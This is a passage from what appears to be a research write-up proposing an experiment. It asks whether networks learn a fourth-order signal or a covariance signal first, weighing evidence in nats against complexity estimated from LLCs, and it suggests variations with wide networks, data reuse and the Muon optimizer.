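The tradeoff favours the fourth-order signal in both versions because that signal is more informative. In version A, an average input provides about 0.10 nats of evidence through the fourth-order signal and 0.02 through the covariance. In version B, it provides about 0.46 and 0.005 nats, respectively. Both signals require the network to find one direction in d dimensions, so they should add similar complexity. Experimenters would need to check this by training a separate network on each signal and estimating the networks' LLCs. If the fourth-order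 solution were more than about five times as complex as the covariance solution, the tradeoff's prediction for version A would change.

When d is large, the theorems already imply that a single neuron trained with SGD on fresh examples learns the covariance first in both versions. The experiment would be more informative with wide or deep networks that reuse their data, since the theorems don't cover them. It could also be repeated with Muon and very large batches. The evidence and the complexity would stay the same, so if the network then learned the fourth-order signal as early as the covariance, the cause would have to be the size of the updates.
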